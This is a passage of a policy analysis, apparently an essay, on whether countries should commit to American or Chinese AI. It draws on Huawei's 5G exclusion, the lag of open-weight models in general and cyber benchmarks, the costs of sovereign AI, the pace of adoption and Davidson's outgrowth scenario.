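The American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the most recent large test and the closest to AI. From about 2018, US officials urged other governments to keep Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks, arguing that Beijing could use it for spying or sabotage. They warned allies that the United States might share less intelligence with those that refused. Huawei's equipment was good and often cheaper, but Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea sold alternatives.

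Britain initially resisted, deciding in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the company's future equipment, and in July the government banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected the decisions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

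Threats over intelligence failed to persuade Britain, but American chip controls changed its decision within two months by making the Chinese product less reliable. Pressure from Conservative members of Parliament also helped. Washington could do the same with AI by denying Chinese companies the chips they need to serve foreign customers.

Other responses varied widely. Australia had excluded Huawei in August 2018, and its officials say they made the decision themselves. Sweden followed in 2020 and Canada in 2022. Germany, whose carmakers feared Chinese retaliation, waited until 2024, when it agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026. By June 2023, only ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Most governments in Africa, the Gulf and South-East Asia allowed Huawei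 to keep selling.

The countries that acted against Chinese equipment were mostly American treaty allies that could afford alternatives. Some also had their own reasons to distrust the equipment, so not every ban was a case of alignment with Washington. The pattern still suggests that an American demand to exclude Chinese AI would divide countries roughly by their security ties, and that many countries without close ties to the United States would keep using it.

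An AI model is easier to replace than a mobile mast, since an office can often change models by editing its software. This makes it cheaper to comply with such a demand and to switch back later. Data centres are more like telephone networks because their owners expect to use the equipment for years.

### Evidence from aid, votes and trade

Individual cases can mislead because historians write more about dramatic refusals than quiet compliance. Economists and political scientists have looked for consistent effects across many countries.

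*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compares the aid countries received while they held one of the UN Security Council's ten temporary two-year seats with the aid they received at other times. American aid rose by 59 percent and UN aid by 8 percent while a country held a seat. For the average developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or about $45 million in years with important diplomatic events. Aid fell again soon after the country left the council.

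The United States was probably paying for influence, because the extra aid began when a country joined the UN Security Council, and joining does not make a country poorer. But Kuziemko and Werker did not measure how the aid affected votes. Their results also fit a short-term purchase better than lasting alignment, since the extra aid stopped when the country left the council and lost its vote.

Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) found in *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* that, from 1992 to 2006, African and Latin American countries that traded more with China were more likely to vote with it in the UN General Assembly on human rights in particular countries. Governments give up little by voting this way, so the result is consistent with the idea that a supplier can get small concessions from many customers. It is weaker evidence that trade would make a country close a military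 base or abandon an ally. Governments that already agree with China may also find it easier to trade with it.

In *Commercial Imperialism?* (2013), Daniel Berger, William Easterly, Nathan Nunn and Shanker Satyanath found that political influence can produce trade. They studied countries whose leaders the CIA helped to install or keep in power between 1947 and 1989. During these interventions, the countries imported more from the United States but did not export more to it. Imports rose most in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive, and much of the increase seems to have come from government purchases. If politics can lead a country to buy American goods, the use of American AI by American allies is poor evidence that the AI made them allies.

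Even extreme trade dependence does not guarantee support for a war. In 2003 Mexico sent almost 90 percent of its exports to the United States and held a temporary seat on the Security Council. It still declined to support a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, which most Mexicans opposed, and the United States gave up seeking a vote.

### Why the outcomes differed

Dependence gave the most leverage when a cut-off would do damage well before the dependent country could find a substitute. Britain had days to save the pound in 1956, and only the United States could arrange a large enough loan. When the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain could take six years to build its own bomb because it faced no immediate attack. For most countries, losing frontier AI in 2026 would be closer to the nuclear case, since older and open-weight models would keep many services running.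 But banks and armed forces under attack could suffer serious damage before they found a substitute.

Fear of invasion made countries accept much larger demands. South Korea gave up a weapons programme, and Romania went to war on Germany's side. Without that fear, governments with highly concentrated trade, such as Turkey in 1940 and Mexico in 2003, could still refuse. American AI is therefore likely to increase Washington's influence more in countries the United States already protects than in countries such as India or Brazil, which do not rely on American troops.

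Allies' compliance also depended on what the United States asked for. They accepted limits on selling weapons technology to an enemy they also feared, but would not give up a pipeline they wanted. An American request to guard model weights would probably meet little resistance in Tokyo or London. A request to stop using cheap Chinese models in ordinary businesses would be more like the pipeline ban, especially if American companies were still using those models.

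## Are the substitutes good enough?

A supplier can demand little from a customer who has a good alternative. For a country that relies on American AI services, the best alternative is usually an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, run on machines the country controls. Most estimates researchers made in 2026 put open models three to seven months behind closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private.

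### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a single scale. It compares the best open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

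A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Open-weight models appear to be further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests, open models were an average of four months behind in early 2026.

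Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from February 2026. On the main network, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. This puts it four to seven months behind, shorter than the six-to-ten-month lag for open models released between January and September 2025.

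In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares performance directly instead of estimating a lag. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated network, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 real flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models managed on about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete success there would not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

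Moonshot's next model did much better. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models were about equal on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest one. Mythos 5 was one of the two models that foreigners lost access to in the June cut-off. Less than five months later, an organisation that had lost it could download a rough equivalent for this kind of work.

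### Why a lag in months can mislead

The number of months doesn't show how much better the newest models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when it appeared in October, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 or 12 points below the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, which may explain part of the increase, but American companies had also released stronger models in the meantime.

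Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers. A ministry's own paperwork is more like a private test, because no developer has seen it. Raschka points out that American laboratories may also have reached a given score months earlier with models they had not released.

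The practical loss is smaller for two other reasons. Once a model can reliably sort customs forms, a better one adds little. The British and American evaluators also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse some security work. The gap between the models they can use is therefore smaller than the gap in the tests.

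Open models are also often cheaper. UK AISI paid about $85 for a long run on its simulated network with Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that the same run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $1.19. A user could therefore make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would not help much on a problem beyond DeepSeek's ability, and DeepSeek got less far into the network. On the short tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28.

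### What a download does not provide

A country that has downloaded a model can use it without the developer's permission, but it still needs chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they fill 3,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 chip holds about 140 gigabytes, so holding the parameters alone takes at least 22 chips, or three servers with eight chips each. Compression could halve the number of chips, probably with some loss of quality.

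Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the model's weights allowed companies with more chips to run it for their own customers. A small country without a data centre might therefore rent a Chinese model from an American cloud, and Washington could then cut the country off again.

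A downloaded model also stays as it was when it was released. The country needs engineers to install it, secure it and connect it to existing systems, and to repeat much of that work for each new version. A company selling a closed service does most of this for its customers.

Future Chinese models may not be free to download. In July 2026, Chinese authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The next month, Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models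 in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Z.ai eventually published the weights, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Chinese companies were still giving away some of their best models late in the year. If all releases stopped, countries could keep using the models they had, but a model three months behind the leading models would be fifteen months behind a year later.

Some licences also restrict what users may do. TechInformed noted that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. Moonshot could close a foreign ministry's account much more easily than it could enforce a licence against a ministry that already has the weights.

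### American pressure on Chinese models

The United States could also discourage the use of Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, make the fullest case for this in a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November. They compare open-weight models with Huawei's and ZTE's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

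The chairmen's seven-month investigation found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. They also call open release a deliberate strategy, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as a way to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

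The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a customer can run a downloaded model without further contact with its developer. The chairmen's point about later versions is stronger. They report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has built its products around one family of models may accept worse terms for the next version to avoid rebuilding those products.

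Some dispute the idea that Chinese models are safely six months behind. An American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate, and the disagreement is mostly about how much safety six months ever provided.

The chairmen's proposals include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was already moving through Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

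Such rules would mainly affect American agencies and their contractors, but the chairmen also recommend working with allies. If an ally agreed to give up Chinese models, its best open-weight fallback might be Ergo, and its lag would grow from about three months to about six. American closed models would then be harder to replace, which would increase Washington's leverage.

### Sovereign AI projects

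Many governments are trying to build some of their own capacity. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023. Forty percent of the countries had only one project.

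Most of these projects still rely on foreign companies. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 63 percent of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. American companies therefore take part in at least half of all such projects, and possibly more, because some governments do not name their suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. But the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after April 2026.

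Disclosed investment is very uneven. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 percent. Other countries rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so actual spending is smaller.

Few governments build their models from scratch. Of the 25 national projects that name the model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They give these governments a second source of models, though the projects usually still depend on American chips.

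About 40 percent of the model projects train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. CNAS finds that all of these models are far behind the frontier, and two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is not a frontier model, so the result suggests only that a modest national model can do one well-chosen job.

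### What it costs to train a model and to run one

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train in 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was multiplying by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a comparable run in 2026 would cost roughly $3 billion, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data centres.

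A country can train a less advanced model for much less. CNAS lists a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, which a group led by SK Telecom trained in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. The table compares these sums with the cost of running an existing model. The assumptions are that an H200 costs $35,000 to buy or $2.50 an hour to rent, and that a ministry sends its model 1 billion tokens a month and receives 200 million in reply.

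| Option | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compete at the frontier | $500 billion over four years | Leicht's estimate for a coalition |
| Complete one frontier training run | $3 billion | Growth from the cost of GPT-4 |
| Train a large model below the frontier | up to $7 million | SK Telecom's chips and training time |
| Run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home | $840,000 for chips | 24 H200s |
| Use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot | $4,000 a month | Moonshot's October prices |
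| Use Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,000 a month | Twice Moonshot's prices |

Averaged over four years, the chips for the home system would cost $17,500 a month before electricity and staff, more than twice the bill for Opus. At this level of use, the ministry would be paying mainly for independence, though a heavier user could spread the same cost over many more requests.

Many governments can afford this sum. An infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million for a shared African computing project at the University of Cape Town would buy the chips for five such systems if it were spent on nothing else. A country that cannot train a frontier model may therefore still be able to run one that was at the frontier a few months ago.

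### Chinese chips as an export

A country that also wanted to avoid American chips would have to look mainly to China, which has few to spare. Even if Huawei exported a quarter of the output Epoch AI expects from it in 2026, those exports would provide less than 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia produces. It is unclear how many chips Huawei exported that year.

Earlier exports seem to have been very small. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. A month earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, but the government quickly backed away from this. The US Commerce Department had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American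 export rules.

Quality is a problem too. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has roughly a third of the computing speed of Nvidia's B200, so 3,000 of them would match the computing speed of about 1,000 B200s. By comparison, a single government cloud in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the B200. Huawei's software is also less reliable. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

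However, Chinese models run on Nvidia chips, so a country does not have to take everything from one side. Many governments will probably combine the two. The United States would then have more leverage through the chips these governments need to expand than through its models, which have a close substitute.

### Whether last year's model is enough

Open models are probably good enough for much everyday work. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that businesses will increasingly use them for repetitive, automated tasks. The House investigation supports his prediction, since Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese open models even though they can buy any American model. But these companies can still switch to a better model whenever a task requires it, which a country that had lost access to closed models could not do.

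Lambert also expects closed laboratories to pull ahead where they can train models directly on feedback from their users. If he is right, the gap could widen in some of the most valuable work while staying small in routine jobs.

Relying on an old model is most dangerous in cyber defence, because attackers can download open models too. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats a wave of serious software flaws disclosed that October as the point at which AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

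UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, but only those with access to the best closed models can use all of it. Suppose a closed model can find the flaws in a bank's software in January, and criminals can download an equally good model in July. If repairs take four months, the bank can finish in May with the closed model. If it has to wait for the open one, it finishes in November, and criminals could exploit the flaws for those four months.

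Many attackers don't have the latest models either, which is a good argument that open models are sufficient for defence against ordinary criminals. The House chairmen describe break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. A bank could test its own systems with the same model. The argument is much weaker for defence against a foreign intelligence service with a closed model of its own.

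Washington would therefore have the most leverage if it could threaten to cut off access for an ally's banks and armed forces in particular, but leaving that ally's banks and weapons systems badly protected would also endanger the United States.

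## Is there time to adapt?

A substitute protects a country only if it is ready before the country needs it. One argument for choosing a side early is that no country will have time to prepare a substitute, because AI will produce blocs in a few years, whereas earlier technologies took decades. This assumes that countries come to depend on AI as quickly as it improves. There is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but much less evidence that dependence is growing as fast.

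### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

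Progress may have sped up again in 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of about 162 in June, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen only about six points in that time. The June score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so chance could explain some of the difference.

The cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute are easier to relate to what governments do than index points are. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version soon succeeded in six.

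The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs in November. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive said he had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

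AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would perform differently. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is still strong evidence of rapid progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol, also tested without safeguards, failed it.

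The institute also measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. At the newer rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older one.

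Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. The newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure those models well.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Leading laboratories now use it to write most of their code and do some of their research. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many laboratory leaders expect. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal considers the timing hard to estimate.

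### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In an extreme version of the fast case, the country that leads in AI comes to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this scenario in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and calls his conclusions tentative.

Davidson argues that a country that gets richer today can't quickly turn its wealth into more workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the automation of physical as well as mental work, would remove this limit. The country could spend its output on chips and robots, whose work would produce more output to reinvest. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

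Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),*

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, that *k* is 1/1,200, and that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The larger bloc doubles its output in ten years, then again in five, then in two and a half. The smaller one needs 15 years for its first doubling.

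| Years from the start | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 17.5 | 480 | 96 | 83% |
| 18.75 | 960 | 107 | 90% |

If both blocs had grown at the same constant rate, the larger one would have kept its 60 percent share indefinitely. In the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite in year 20, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

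Trade also makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. A country could do so only if it started with more than half of the world's output, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. But the United States and its allies together already have more than half. He thinks the most likely case is that these countries form a coalition and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

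This would give American allies a strong reason to join early, but membership might not protect them for long. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this. An ally would have to rely on one of these, much as in the Vassal's Wager.

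Davidson is less troubled that no country makes everything it needs. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leading country whose economy doubled every year could recover quickly, or it could avoid most of the loss by reducing its trade gradually.

He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Copying an invention is easier than making it, and a rival can train a model on a better model's answers or take a robot apart to see how it works. American AI companies could also earn a great deal by helping workers abroad build robots, for example in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation.

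To prevent this, Washington would have to ban many profitable sales and accept that Chinese companies might make those sales instead. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. American policy in 2026 does not look like such an effort, because the government restricted some models and chips but also promoted full AI packages abroad and approved some Nvidia sales to China. Secrets might become easier to keep if AI systems replaced human researchers, who now spread them by changing jobs or talking to colleagues.

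The doubling time also determines whether other countries could respond. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion worth of factories and robots that can build more of themselves. If they doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, it would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, long enough for governments to intervene or competitors to catch up. Davidson has estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though he later came to think faster growth was more plausible.

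### Why use lags behind invention

Chip factories can take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began making advanced chips there in late 2024. Data centres can be built faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large one in Memphis in about four months in 2024, but brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. New power plants and transmission lines often take longer to build than the data centres they supply.

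A middle power cannot quickly make its own advanced chips, nor can the United States quickly replace its suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Those countries' leverage over Washington should therefore outlast the lead of any particular AI model.

Organisations also change slowly. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technology with many uses shifts power towards the countries that spread it most widely through their economies, which are not always the countries that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-based production across more industries. The benefits took decades to appear. If AI follows this pattern, a middle power has time to adapt, and may gain more by training engineers than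 by building a national model. AI may not follow it, however, because it can do part of an engineer's job, which none of Ding's historical technologies could.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving a model, building a useful product around it and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work instead of just replacing the steam engine. Hospitals have a further reason to adopt AI slowly, because a mistake can kill someone.

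Tests on ordinary work support some of this caution. In an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate those jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in later tests with these two models, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index, no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can be useful without replacing a whole employee, but an office that still has capable staff can manage without it more easily.

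National statistics show no sharp break either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. Productivity figures are little help in predicting what AI could do in 2030, but they are good evidence that most of the American economy had not yet reorganised around AI. Most other economies had probably not gone much further.

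Armies have often been slow to adapt too. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany did not show until 1940 how much they could achieve when combined with radios and aircraft. France had good tanks that year and still lost. War can shorten this process considerably, as Ukraine's use of drones shows, so a government at peace should not assume that it would have 24 years to adapt.

### The nuclear and AI calendars

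Comparisons with earlier blocs usually refer to the Cold War. In the table, the year counts start from the first atomic test in July 1945 and from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Years from the start | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The McMahon Act restricts nuclear sharing, even with allies | |
| 2.1 | | The United States issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 3.0 | | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration |
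| 3.6 | | WAICO's founders sign their agreement |
| 3.7 | Twelve countries sign the NATO treaty | |
| 4.0 | | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 4.1 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb | |
| 9.8 | The Soviet Union and its allies form the Warsaw Pact | |
| 23.0 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | |

On this scale, AI groupings have not formed much faster than NATO did, and NATO members made a far more serious commitment. The claim that earlier arrangements took decades fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty much better than it fits NATO. That treaty has no counterpart in AI, because neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires members to give up a technology permanently.

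The choice of starting dates changes the result only slightly. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in June 2017. Counting from those dates, NATO took about ten years to form and Pax Silica eight and a half.

The technology was also only part of the reason either set of groupings formed. Both times, governments could organise quickly because they already knew which country they feared. Western European governments wanted NATO mainly because they feared the Soviet army and had watched communists take power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. The United States and China were rivals well before ChatGPT, and Washington imposed its main controls on advanced chips nearly two months before the chatbot's release.

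### Signing quickly and depending slowly

A country comes to depend on foreign technology through thousands of small decisions. Suppose a tax office starts using an American AI model to check returns. In the first year it keeps its old software and all its inspectors, so losing the model would be a nuisance. By the third year it may have shut down the old software and stopped replacing inspectors who retire. Losing the model would then delay refunds and reduce revenue, even if the contract with the supplier had not changed.

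The June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos came early in this process. The same shutdown in 2031 could do much more damage if hospitals and banks had dismissed the people who knew how to work without AI.

Dependence could still grow faster than it did with electricity, because an office needs no new wiring to use a chatbot and employees can adopt one before their managers have a policy. Programmers may be the first to find it hard to work without one. A government that tracks only its official contracts would miss much of this dependence. It could learn more by switching a service off for a day and seeing which work stops.

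Signing a declaration may also lead to dependence later. A country that has promised to protect sensitive technology may exclude Chinese suppliers from its data centres, which would leave it with fewer alternatives when it renews its contracts. That effect would take years to appear, and the San Francisco Declaration was only three weeks old in early December 2026.

### What speed changes

Faster progress leaves less time to build alternatives. Suppose a national computing system takes four years to build, and a cut-off would not do serious harm until the country has used foreign AI for eight years. The government can then wait up to four years before it starts. If adoption speeds up and serious harm becomes possible after three years, the country will be exposed for a year even if work begins immediately, and each year of delay adds another. AI might also shorten the building time, for example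 by helping programmers rewrite software that works only on Nvidia's chips.

Speed also shortens a supplier's advantage. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months, while some past demands by great powers took years to produce results. Germany, for example, took about six years to agree on removing Huawei from its core networks. If a supplier relied on one exceptional model, the customer might have a substitute before the negotiations ended.

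The supplier can keep its leverage by releasing better models, if the customer needs them. AISI warned that the lag it measured in open models' cyber abilities did not show whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the newer Mythos 5 on some networks, but American models have improved again. A bank that needs the newest model for its defences therefore still depends on the supplier, even though each model's advantage is brief.

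Leverage from chips will probably last much longer than leverage from any one model, because a factory that makes comparable chips takes years to build. Fast progress in software could make chips more valuable in the meantime, because better models give people more reasons to use AI.

Early commitment is riskier when the best supplier keeps changing. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 successive models set the record on Epoch's index, and the lead passed between companies five times. A government that signed a long exclusive contract with the leader would probably have had second-best models within months. However, all 13 models were American. China's Kimi K3 scored about 157 in July 2026, roughly equal to the American record five months earlier. Committing to the United States therefore looked much safer than committing to any one American company, at least for a country that wanted the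 best model and trusted Washington to supply it.

The sooner a better offer arrives, the more a country could lose by having signed an exclusive contract. Suppose a ten-year exclusive contract is worth 10 a year to a country, and a contract it can leave at any time is worth 9. Another supplier then makes an offer worth 15 a year, which the country can accept only if it has the flexible contract. If the offer comes after eight years, the flexible contract yields a total of 102 over the decade, barely more than the exclusive contract's 100. If it comes after three years, the flexible contract yields 132.

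By December 2026 neither Pax Silica nor WAICO had stopped accepting members. Pax Silica had roughly quadrupled its membership in its first year, and WAICO was open to any state. A country that waited a year to negotiate better terms would probably still have been able to join. Waiting would be the greater risk if the leading bloc were about to stop admitting members and grow as Davidson describes, because latecomers would then lose far more than the difference between two contracts.

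## What quantum technology adds

Encryption is the area where quantum technology already affects relations between states, although no publicly known quantum computer can break it. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, warned that adversaries were storing encrypted information to decrypt later. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reproduces the warning. Governments therefore cannot delay protecting their secrets, even though they can wait a year before committing to an AI supplier. Quantum computers are too limited to give their owners much power over other countries. So far the technology has mostly added to the ties between countries that were already allies.

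### How a recorded message becomes readable

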